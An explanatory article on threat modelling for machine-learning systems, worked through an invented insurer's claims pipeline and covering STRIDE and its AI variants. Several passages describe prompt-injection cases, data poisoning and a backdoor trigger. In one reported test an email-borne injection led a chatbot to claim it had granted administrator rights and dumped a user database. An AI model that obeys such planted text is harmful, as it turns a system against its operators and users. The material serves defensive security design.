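# Threat modelling and adversary simulation for machine-learning systems

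## What a threat model is, and what machine learning adds

Threat modelling is a way of finding security problems in a system by reasoning about its design, ideally before it is built. Threat modellers describe the system, work out how somebody could abuse or break it, decide what to do about each possibility, and check their work. The record they keep is called a threat model. Engineers developed the practice for ordinary software, much of it at Microsoft from about 1999, and now apply it to systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes partly from patterns in data and partly from rules a programmer wrote.

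Four questions organise most of this work. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates their drafting to between 2006 and 2014. The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description of the system, often a sketch on a whiteboard. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to reopen everything it has already finished, where changes are most expensive. "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that people with no security training can answer it without first debating what counts as a threat. In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram, had found threats and had filed the tickets, and now also covers whether the effort was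 worthwhile.

Adam Shostack spent nearly a decade at Microsoft and now runs a firm that teaches the method, so he has an interest in its success. His firm's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Associates, 2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes the questions as standard at organisations including Anthropic, Google and the US Food and Drug Administration.

In practice, threat modelling happens mostly in a meeting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends at least two hours, and Microsoft expects the team to spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works. The team then writes an entry for each threat, recording who the attacker is, what conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and the consequences for the people and property affected. Microsoft regards the threat model as incomplete until the team has copied these entries into its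 ordinary list of work.

### An invented insurer

In this invented example, a motor insurer receives 20,000 claims a month. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, reads each claim's documents. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, scores the claim for fraud risk. If the score is low and the claim is under £1,000, the system pays automatically. It does this 12,000 times a month, so it could pay out up to £12 million a month without a human decision.

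Ten adjusters handle the other 8,000 claims over 20 working days. Each can handle 40 a day, so they have no spare capacity, and if one is off sick for a day, 40 claims are left waiting. The insurer retrains the classifier every month on the outcomes of past claims.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

A machine-learning researcher and a security engineer would write different threat models for this system. The researcher would describe an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model is typically a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and it forms part of the defence under test. For the fraud classifier, the researcher might assume that the attacker wants a false claim to score low, can choose everything written on the claim, knows nothing about the classifier's internals, and sees only whether the claim is paid.

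This precision makes security claims testable. The statement that a classifier "resists manipulation" is too vague to test, but an experiment can disprove the claim that an attacker with those exact powers succeeds less than one time in a hundred.

Researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Researchers assume a white-box attacker when they want to test a defence against the worst case.

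The engineer's threat model covers the whole system and ends in decisions. At the insurer, it would include the classifier, the web form, the payment account, the adjusters' logins and the records used for monthly retraining. The researcher's statement can be one entry in it, under "What can go wrong?". *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) uses both senses in one section, first describing threat modelling as an engineering technique and then covering the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

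Readers go wrong when they treat a defence that held against the attacker stated in a threat model as evidence that a product is secure. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes that the attacker in such a threat model is hypothetical and may not resemble anyone in the real world. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 that someone had doctored to mislead it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation on which much of the research literature concentrates.

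*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) also criticises research for often treating an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as simply present or absent, and notes that organisations will pay for a defence only if it costs less than the losses they expect from the attack. Some of the gap between research and practice comes from the analyst's position relative to the system. Shostack separates the people who create a system from those who study it from outside, such as scientists or consumers comparing products, and points out that the outsiders have different information and choices. A researcher with no access to the insurer's payment process can still make precise claims about an attacker.

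### Diagrams, boundaries and STRIDE

Engineers commonly answer "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. In the insurer's diagram, the policyholder is an outside party, the language model and the classifier are processes, and the archive of past claims is a data store. Data flow diagrams are older than threat modelling, and Shostack accepts other kinds of drawing. *Diagrams versus Models (Threat Model Thursday)* (Shostack, 2026) distinguishes diagrams from formal models. A diagram shows a boundary only as a dotted line, whereas a formal model records properties, such as the account each component runs under, so that software can locate the boundaries automatically.

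A boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts with different owners, privileges or levels of trust. Microsoft's examples include the point where the public internet meets a private network. Requests that cross a boundary often need proof of identity and permission, and the data they carry may need checking. Claim documents cross a boundary when a policyholder submits them, and control crosses another when a low score triggers a payment.

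Many texts use the term "trust boundary". Shostack (2026), in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, dropped "trust" because some students got stuck on what it meant. He also notes that people use "boundary" for three things at once: the location, the policy that ought to apply there, and the mechanism that enforces the policy. Distinguishing them is useful because anyone can draw a line on a diagram where no mechanism exists.

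The best-known prompt for "What can go wrong?" is STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft article dated 1 April 1999, recommended it to the company's product teams. Outsiders could not read the article for more than a decade. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* credits it as the first to give structure to the search for threats. By Shostack's account, his own paper from that period simply presented what the experts thought. The examples below come from the 1999 article.

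| Item | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A web page imitates the log-on screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder alters messages as they cross a network |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A user denies having sent an unsigned message |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic |
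| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of connection requests crashes a server |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An ordinary user exploits a programming error to become an administrator |

A team takes each element of the diagram and asks whether any of the six threats applies. Microsoft finds the list useful for novices but warns that it can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would catch. Kohnfelder and Garg listed threats beyond these six that software alone cannot deal with, such as an administrator who turns rogue, and said that these need policies and procedures.

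### The attacks that machine learning adds

Everything in the table can happen to the insurer. Its two models also expose it to attacks through training data, ordinary-looking inputs and plain language. Shostack + Associates' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* separates these threats to a model from threats that come from a model, such as phishing emails it could write for a criminal.

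Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it later behaves wrongly. Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. In the incidents they describe, however, the systems kept learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of conversation with Twitter users, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. The insurer's monthly retraining creates a similar opening, because a fraudulent claim archived as honest becomes a training example. Poisoning a language model can take little data. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, cites October 2025 research by Souly and colleagues that put the amount at roughly 250 documents, across a very wide range of model sizes.

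In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the finished model misjudges, without tampering with its training. Researchers have misled face recognition this way with printed spectacle frames. Recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That many are easy to send to an online service that answers anyone. Against the insurer, every query is a filed claim, and a thousand of them would make up a twentieth of the month's intake. Cruder methods may be enough. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of somebody else.

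In model theft, also known as model extraction, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to reconstruct the model. This method cannot produce an exact copy, but a copy that performs about as well may be all the attacker needs. Theft is often a step towards another attack. With a copy of the fraud classifier, for example, a fraudster could practise evading it without filing any claims.

Training data extraction recovers records from the trained model. A weaker attack, membership inference, establishes only that a particular record was in the training set. That alone is damaging if the set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease. Past motor claims may describe injuries, so these attacks could also harm the insurer. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn about a single record, protects against both attacks but reduces accuracy somewhat.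 It gives no guarantee against theft of the model.

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate for interview. This is *indirect* injection, since the applicant never uses the system directly. Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* gives an example closer to insurance, in which an expense claim includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve out-of-policy expenses than to argue. A repair invoice could include a similar sentence.

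### Where methods made for ordinary software strain

In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line of code that decides whether to pay, but the classifier's scores come from numerical settings that training produced. Retraining changes those settings without any programmer editing the code, so a threat model finished in March may describe a system that behaves differently in April. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms also lack the formal security proofs that cryptographers often have. The evidence for defences comes from experiments, and later attacks have defeated many of those defences; one group of researchers got past 13. For a learned component, the answer to "Did we do a good job?" is therefore usually a success rate that covers only the attacks someone thought to try.

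A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to reason about ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. It also objects to ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, because a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. At the insurer's 20,000 claims a month, such a failure would happen by chance about once in four years, but an attacker who has found the rare input can submit it repeatedly.

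The mixing of data and instructions is the harder problem. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, the attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never runs the user's input as a command. David C argues that developers can't separate instructions from data this way in a language model. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's invoice as one stretch of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Training and filtering can make injection harder, but he thinks nobody may ever stop it completely.

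He would therefore treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers, and use ordinary code to restrict what it can do. He likes the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While reading an invoice, the insurer's language model would then have no more privileges than the claimant. In the diagram, a boundary therefore runs through the model's input, and something outside the model has to enforce it.

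Practitioners disagree about how much of the older method machine learning overturns. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, written for Shostack's firm, concedes that boundaries become fuzzier but maintains that the four questions still organise the work. Microsoft's article on AI risk describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that risks "can be 100% mitigated". That is unfair, because Microsoft's own guidance on design review rejects all-or-nothing security, and Kohnfelder and Garg accepted in 1999 that a team might reasonably leave some denial-of-service threats alone, provided it identified them and gave its reasons. Dandy's position is the stronger one, but machine learning does change the answer to "What are we going to do about it?", which lies more often in the design around the model than in the model.

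### What a security architect does

The security architect is responsible for making that design secure, rather than for securing the code or monitoring the system day to day. The architect decides which components may communicate and with what privileges, where the checks go, and what happens when a check fails. The architect also records which risks the design leaves open and reviews them when the design changes.

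At the insurer, the architect would have to decide whether the language model can influence a payment directly or can only fill in fields for other software to check. The £1,000 limit could depend on a figure the model read from an invoice or on one that ordinary code has verified. Somebody must also decide who may edit the outcome records before each retraining. The architect probably doesn't know enough to answer all this alone, which is one reason to hold the meeting. Microsoft suggests inviting the engineers who build and test the system, product owners who can weigh security against business goals, security analysts, and people who are good at breaking software. That list doesn't clearly include the adjusters, who see 8,000 claims a month and know what an odd one looks like.

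## Starting from the system diagram

The oldest starting point for a threat-modelling meeting is a drawing of the system, which engineers often have already. It shows where data from outsiders enters and which parts handle it afterwards. With the drawing and a short list of discussion prompts, a team can repeat the analysis every week as the design changes.

Microsoft chose data flow diagrams because they are easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve data moving through the system, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. Shostack wrote the paper in 2008, when he was responsible for the company's threat modelling method, and he assumed that most people using it had at most two hours of recent training. Some earlier methods had up to 11 steps. Advice to "think like an attacker" had meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit it. Shostack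 compares it to asking security experts to think like a professional chef. Brainstorming could work for experts, but even they had trouble covering everything or reaching the same result twice.

The main argument for starting from the diagram is therefore that ordinary engineers can do it. Security specialists are scarce, and a modest method that engineers apply to each change may catch more threats over a year than a better one that can be applied only when a specialist is available. Shostack called the approach useful but declined to call it the right one.

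### The procedure, applied to the claims system

The team first draws the path of an ordinary claim. A policyholder submits documents through a web form, which passes them to the language model. The model extracts fields for the fraud classifier, whose score determines whether the claim goes to the payment service or to an adjuster. The drawing also has to show how the classifier is trained. The outcome of every claim goes into the archive, and a monthly job retrains the classifier on that archive and puts the new version in a model store, from which the live system loads it. These additions create a loop in the drawing, because this month's decisions become next month's training data.

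Next the team marks the boundaries at the form, the language model's input and the payment trigger, along with two in the retraining loop. If claims staff can edit outcomes and data scientists run the retraining, data passes between owners at the archive. It passes between owners again when the live system accepts a new classifier from the model store.

Then the team applies STRIDE to each element. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen taught their students a version in which the kind of element determines which threats to consider (*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*). An outside party can be spoofed or repudiate an action. Data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and a store that holds logs also faces repudiation. A process faces all six STRIDE threats.

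The insurer's diagram has two outside parties (the policyholder and the adjusters, whom the software doesn't control), five processes, two data stores and 11 data flows. If the archive counts as a log, these elements produce 4 + 30 + 7 + 33 = 74 questions. If a team follows Microsoft's advice and spends the first of its two hours agreeing on how the system works, it has about 49 seconds for each question. Teams therefore group similar elements and analyse one from each group. Six of the insurer's entries might read as follows.

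| Element | Threat | How it could happen | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | Spoofing | A thief files a claim with a stolen login | Check identity again before paying a new bank account |
| Claims archive | Tampering | An insider relabels fraudulent claims as honest before retraining | Require a second person to approve changed outcomes |
| Retraining job | Repudiation | Nobody can show who ran it or on which data | Record the person, data and settings for each version |
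| Model store | Information disclosure | An intruder copies the classifier and practises against it | Restrict access to the retraining job and the live system |
| Referrals to adjusters | Denial of service | Someone files hundreds of odd-looking claims, and genuine ones wait behind them | Limit the claims one policy can file in a week |
| Language model | Elevation of privilege | A sentence in an invoice tells the model to approve the claim | Let the model fill in fields only, and let ordinary code decide |

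Shostack ranked redesign first among the possible responses, followed by standard protections such as access controls, custom protections (with caution), and last, accepting the risk. The insurer's response for the language model is a redesign. Finally, the team checks that the diagram still matches the code, that the team has considered the listed threats for every element, and that each threat it found has a response.

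Evasion is missing from the table. A claimant who words a false claim so that it scores low hasn't impersonated anyone or changed data without permission, since he is allowed to write his own claim on the form. An analyst who already knows about evasion can file it under tampering or elevation of privilege, but one who doesn't is unlikely to think of it from the six categories.

### Putting the learning parts on the drawing

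Microsoft tried to close this gap in November 2019. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, told the company's reviewers to change how they viewed trust boundaries. Reviewers were to assume that an attacker had already compromised both the training data and whoever supplied it, and to treat the training data stores as part of the system under review. The guidance called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. It predates prompt injection, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but many of the questions it added suit the insurer well:

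- If someone tampered with your training data, how would you know?
- Do you train on inputs that users supply?
- Can you isolate the bad data and go back to an earlier version of the model?
- Does the model return raw confidence scores that an outsider could record and use to copy it?
- If the outputs were wrong but caused no errors, how would you notice?

The insurer trains its model on past claims, which users supply. It reveals only whether it has paid a claim, which gives anyone trying to copy the model little information.

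Marshall and colleagues also matched each new attack to an older one, so that security engineers and data scientists could discuss it without learning each other's field. They compared an input crafted to produce a chosen wrong answer to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls the model. They compared random misclassification to a temporary denial of service.

Shostack replied two months later in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He argued that asking whether a team trains on user-supplied inputs is much the same as asking whether it put the training data on its diagram. He saw the question as a reminder to track all boundaries, not as a new view of them. He also wanted the questions in the future tense ("how will you know?"), because review questions suggest an adviser who arrives at the end of a project. But he conceded that he would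 not expect a STRIDE analysis by people without special training to uncover perturbation attacks, a form of evasion that makes small changes to an input.

He was right that the old method already had room for training data, but in practice people were leaving it off the diagram. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) reviewed earlier studies and found no common way of drawing a model. One study had drawn it as a single outside party. The method's rules consider only spoofing and repudiation for an outside party, so an analyst following them would never ask whether someone could alter or steal the model.

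Their own case was a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They drew data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring as four processes, and the store of finished models as a data store. Three of the diagram's six boundaries enclosed machine-learning parts. One separated data preparation from training, because different teams might handle the labelled data and an attacker would want access to it in order to poison it. They found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts, of which eight were attacks on learning itself and ten were conventional.

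Putting both kinds of threat on one diagram shows how they combine. An eavesdropper who records the queries sent to the model and the predictions it returns could use them to build a copy and practise evasion on it. A security engineer might consider only the eavesdropping, while a machine-learning researcher might consider only what an attacker can do with the copy. Four outside experts agreed that the threats Jaal and Bahsi listed were relevant, but three said that some threats, including rogue employees and backdoors, deserved more attention. The experts came from the researchers' professional networks, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list was complete.

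Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, did the same for a medical chatbot. Their diagram has seven processes, four data stores, five outside parties, 33 data flows and eight boundaries. They drew the language model as a process because it acts on what it receives, and because someone could impersonate it or use it to gain privileges. Prompt injection appeared both in the flow from the user to the web application, where a security team can filter inputs, and in the model itself, where data scientists can train it to refuse. Because the two teams often work separately, it helps to show them that they share this problem.

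Nagaraja and Bahsi excluded poisoning as a matter for the model supplier's contract. They also excluded overreliance because they assumed the model's outputs were trustworthy, which is hard to defend in a medical system. They ran the model on their own infrastructure, but note that they would have drawn a supplier's hosted model as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. An insurer that rents its language model could therefore miss prompt injection as a threat to that element just because the diagram shows the model as an outside party instead of a process.

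In both studies, the researchers used the diagram to find where the system could be attacked, but they needed published lists of attacks to know which ones to look for. For the chatbot, these lists included the attack library MITRE ATLAS.

### Changing the prompts

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a method's findings depend on its list of attacks. The researchers applied three diagram-based methods to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails with a language model and writes market reports. One method, which combined STRIDE with older attacks on machine learning, missed prompt injection. The other two listed prompt injection among their attacks, and both found it in all four processes studied. None of the three found supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency, which means giving a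 model more power than its task needs. The best methods covered four of the nine risks that applied from a practitioners' list of ten. The study tested only one system, and the researchers themselves judged which findings matched which risks.

One remedy is to keep STRIDE's six terms and give them new meanings. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does this. It is unrelated to the asset-based method of the same name from 2021–22. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, for instance through a free service that records whatever its users type. Tampering becomes poisoning, and repudiation becomes losing any record that links an output to its source. Information disclosure covers reconstructing training data through repeated queries, denial of service covers inputs that consume excessive computing power, and elevation of privilege covers getting past a model's safety training. Evasion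 still has no category of its own, although the framework recommends a tool for testing it. A team that adopted only the new meanings would also stop checking for stolen logins, which spoofing originally covered.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz have analysts tag "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram but do not define the term. A sensible reading is a boundary whose check works only some of the time. An ordinary login check rejects a wrong password every time, whereas a language model told to treat an invoice as data will usually comply but may not. The insurer's diagram should show that this protection can fail.

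In their own test, they sent 50 hostile prompts, three times each, to a chatbot built on the small open model Llama-3-8b. In one attack, an email contained instructions to make a customer an administrator and print the user database, and the chatbot replied that it had done both. They score risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. They rated the likelihood 4 and the impact 5, giving a risk of 4 × 5 = 20, the lowest score that counts as critical. They then stripped markup from incoming documents and wrapped emails in tags marking them as data. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80% to 15%, and they lowered the likelihood to 2, giving a risk of 2 × 5 = 10, or medium.

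That second score looks too low. Their likelihood scale measures how much skill and equipment an attack requires, and the tags changed neither. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance, a fraudster who filed five claims would succeed at least once 56% of the time. The scores also depend on the rater's opinion, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge. A colleague who rated the original likelihood 3 would have calculated a score of 15, which counts only as high. Writing about an earlier Microsoft scoring scheme in 2008, Shostack warned that numbers without defined scales can make a judgement look like a calculation.

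His own remedy, published in July 2026, keeps STRIDE unchanged and adds a second list for the parts of a system that use a language model. The list is called PHANTOM-B, after the initials of its eight prompts, which are shown here with questions for the insurer.

| Prompt | Question for the claims system |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Could text in an invoice steer the model? |
| Hallucination | What happens if it reports a repair that no document mentions? |
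| Anthropomorphization | Are we expecting it to feel bound by an instruction, as an employee would? |
| Non-explainability | Can we tell a claimant why we refused to pay? |
| Training issues | What errors, accidental or planted, might have come with the model we chose? |
| Over-reliance | Which of its outputs does nobody check? |
| Missing security engineering | Did we skip access controls or ordinary threat modelling in the rush? |
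| Biases | Does it summarise claims differently depending on the claimant's name? |

Shostack intends these as prompts for finding threats and warns that a threat may not fit neatly under any of them. Several cover failures that can happen without an attacker. Over-reliance can also affect the threat modelling itself. One of his students called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" even though it had no boundaries on it.

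The list covers only organisations that call a language model, whether they run it themselves or rent it. These organisations cannot change the model's training data, but they can take it into account when choosing a model. Shostack's aim in *Why PHANTOM-B?* is to stay with what a product team can control and to finish in under an hour. The insurer could use the list for its language model, but it would need something else for the fraud classifier, which it trains itself.

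Shostack also leaves out defences, because other publications cover them amply and they change faster than the threats do. Google's framework for securing AI does the same. Omitting defences keeps the list short enough to fit on a wallet card, as Shostack + Associates intended, but Shostack wrote in 2008 that telling engineers about a problem without a way to fix it frustrates many of them. He reports developing the list with large cloud companies and banks, but gives no figures for how many threats it helps people find. Even so, adding a second list seems safer than redefining the first, since the old threats to the web form and the payment service remain.

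### Where an agent belongs

Some critics think the diagram itself is the problem when a system includes an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses its own next steps and uses other software to carry them out. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes such an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. One part of the system may treat it as a trusted insider while another has to treat it as a possible attacker. If an element's type determines which threats to consider, an agent that is every type has no fixed place on the diagram. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) says that STRIDE does not model agents' emergent behaviour well, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) gives STRIDE a seventh category for attacks specific to agents.

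Suppose the insurer lets its language model write to garages for estimates, remember their answers, look up old claims and approve payments. The model now takes in data as a pipeline does, acts as a member of staff would and calls other services, so it can be drawn as several elements. Its memory is a data store, each tool it can use is a separate process, and the text it reads arrives along data flows from people with different levels of authority. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists places where boundaries arise, including where outside content enters the model's working text, where stored memory enters a new session, where the agent calls a tool and where one agent contacts another. All of these fit on an ordinary data flow diagram.

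*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports an attempt to do this for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The researchers drew its data flows and found three main boundaries, including the point where user input enters the agent's core and the point where the agent reaches out over the network. At each boundary, they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between the two. Four of the six STRIDE categories applied. The researchers split tampering in two because hostile text could corrupt either the prompt or the agent's use of its tools. They used the answers to decide which parts of the code to inspect.

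Bishop Fox accepts that STRIDE is enough when an AI component only fetches data from an internal store, because replacing the component with ordinary software would hardly change the threats. For agents with wider powers, it recommends adding MAESTRO, a framework organised by architectural layer, and treating the agent as a potential insider threat.

Splitting the agent into parts solves the problem of where to place it on the diagram, provided the team draws every flow the agent's permissions allow. Designers tend to draw the flows they expect, but an agent chooses its route while running. If the insurer's agent can read all past claims to check one, the arrow should come from the whole archive. The diagram will then show what the agent can reach, but not what it will do with that access, so the complaint about emergent behaviour still applies.

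### How many threats analysts miss

The evidence that most challenges this view comes from studies of people using it. Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 master's students who applied STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams each found an average of 21 valid threats, reported five that were wrong and overlooked 39. On average, they found 36% of the existing threats (recall), and 81% of the threats they reported were correct (precision). In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had logins and permissions. Their recall was 31% and their precision was 76%.

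The work was also slow. Teams in the first two years found 1.8 valid threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. Students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. One team found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. The first team had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but also reported the most false threats.

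Defenders of the diagram can answer some of this. The participants were students, although they had more training than Shostack assumed most practitioners at Microsoft had. More importantly, the study did not compare STRIDE with any other method, so it gives no reason to think that people would miss fewer threats by starting somewhere else. It also contains some slight evidence in STRIDE's favour. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams had to write requirements for authentication, and all four assumed that some form of it existed. Afterwards they asked for strong passwords, encrypted transmission of credentials, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins.

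Scandariato and colleagues counted missed threats against STRIDE's own catalogue. Better training or a fuller checklist might therefore recover many of them. But a threat outside the catalogue could not count as missed, so the true share of missed threats could be higher for a system containing a language model. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) point out in *ThreMoLIA* that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, so any such percentage depends on which list the researchers use.

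Changing how analysts move through the diagram has not clearly helped. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students work either element by element or interaction by interaction. They found no significant difference in precision or in valid threats per hour, but could not show that the two variants were equivalent. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete.

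The insurer can at least estimate how many threats it has missed by having two groups analyse the same diagram separately, a method borrowed from wildlife counts. If each group finds 20 threats and seven appear on both lists, they have found 33 between them, but the likely total is about 20 × 20 ÷ 7, or 57. That estimate is probably still too low, because both groups are likely to spot the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones.

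## Starting from assets and known attacks

The insurer's diagram has 20 elements, but it doesn't show that corrupting the claims archive would do more harm than slowing down the web form. A team that applies STRIDE to those elements is also unlikely to think of evasion. To address these gaps, a team can start from its assets, meaning anything whose theft, corruption or loss would matter, and work out how an attacker could harm each one. Or it can start from an attack library, a catalogue of known techniques, and check which of them would work against its own system.

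### What the insurer has to lose

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on AI risk recommends this approach under the heading "Start with assets, not attacks". Its list of assets extends well beyond databases and passwords to users' safety, users' trust in the system's output, the integrity of prompts and instructions, and the integrity of an agent's actions and their effects. Microsoft's companion page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, adds the correctness of responses. Microsoft believes that teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. It gives no figures for either claim, but the claim about neglect is plausible because users' trust is not stored in any element of a data flow diagram.

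The insurer's list might include the money it can pay out, claimants' injury details, the recorded outcomes in the archive, the fraud classifier, the language model's instructions, and claimants' belief that the company treats them fairly. An engineer can't do much to protect a belief, but Microsoft suggests asking which actions the system should never take, which turns a vague asset into a rule. At the insurer, every claim that the system does not pay automatically goes to an adjuster, so the software never refuses anyone. If the team writes that down as a rule, an engineer can test it after every change. Two more rules might be that the system never pays into an account added that day and never shows one claimant's records to another.

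### Impact and likelihood

The team then has to decide which failures to deal with first. Microsoft objects to multiplying impact by likelihood because even rare failures happen often at a large scale. If a service handles two billion interactions a day and fails badly once in a million, it will fail badly 2,000 times a day.

That argument shows a mistake about units more than a fault in multiplication, because the product would have been large if the analyst had entered the likelihood as 2,000 a day. A better argument is that multiplication ignores whether an organisation can survive a loss. Suppose the insurer wrongly pays one in 1,000 of its 12,000 automatic claims each month, at an average of £900. Those errors cost 12 × £900 = £10,800 a month. Suppose also that an attacker could take over the payment decision and drain a full month's £12 million. If the team expects this once in 100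 years, or 1,200 months, the average cost is £12 million ÷ 1,200 = £10,000 a month. Multiplication therefore ranks the small errors above the theft, even though the insurer can absorb the errors indefinitely and the theft might ruin it.

Microsoft's alternative is to set priorities by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. Rare, severe failures may be handled through human review and manual escalation, while frequent ones need automated controls. The insurer would deal with the theft first, perhaps with an alarm that halts payments until a manager releases them. For the small errors, ordinary code could compare the invoice total with the figure the language model extracted. The large service could not rely on people to review its 2,000 daily failures, because at ten minutes each that would take 333 hours a day, or more than 40 people working eight-hour shifts.

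However, a team can imagine more catastrophes than it has time to prevent, so it has to judge likelihood as well as impact when choosing among them.

### From assets to attacks

An analyst who knows which assets matter must still work out how an attacker could harm them. For this, Mauri and Damiani adapted a method from reliability engineering, in work from 2021 and in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Their method, the older STRIDE-AI, uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and the effects of each failure. Mauri and Damiani list the failure modes of the assets that a machine-learning system uses or produces at each stage of its life cycle. They then match each failure to the security property it damages and to a STRIDE threat. For the insurer's archive, one failure mode is that recorded outcomes no longer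 match what happened. This damages integrity, so the analyst looks for tampering.

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), describes a more specific "bottom-up" method based on capabilities. A capability is a degree of control or visibility an attacker has over an asset, such as the ability to read, change or add to it. A team using the method lists the assets at each stage of data collection, training and deployment. For every vulnerability it has found, conventional or specific to AI, the team records the capability an attacker would gain and which kind of attacker could gain it. For parts it has bought or downloaded, it records what it assumes an attacker could have done before the parts arrived, and why. The insurer's record might begin like this.

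| Asset | Capability | Who could have it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add to it | Any policyholder | File a claim, which later enters the archive |
| Training data | Change it permanently | Claims staff | Edit a recorded outcome |
| Claim documents | Write them | Any policyholder | Fill in the form |
| Fraud classifier | Observe some decisions | Any policyholder | See whether the insurer paid |
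| Fraud classifier | Copy it | An intruder in the model store | Download the file |
| Language model | Change it before delivery | Assumed to be nobody | The insurer got it from its maker and checked the file |

Separately, the team lists the minimum capabilities each known attack requires. An attack is in scope if the record contains a match for every requirement. Otherwise, the team rules it out and notes the reason.

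Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor attack on a filter for offensive advertisements. The attacker puts a faint visual pattern into training images labelled harmless, and the filter learns to pass anything that carries the pattern. The attack requires two capabilities: adding to the training data and putting the pattern into later advertisements. An attacker who can't afford advertising space has only the first, so the attack fails.

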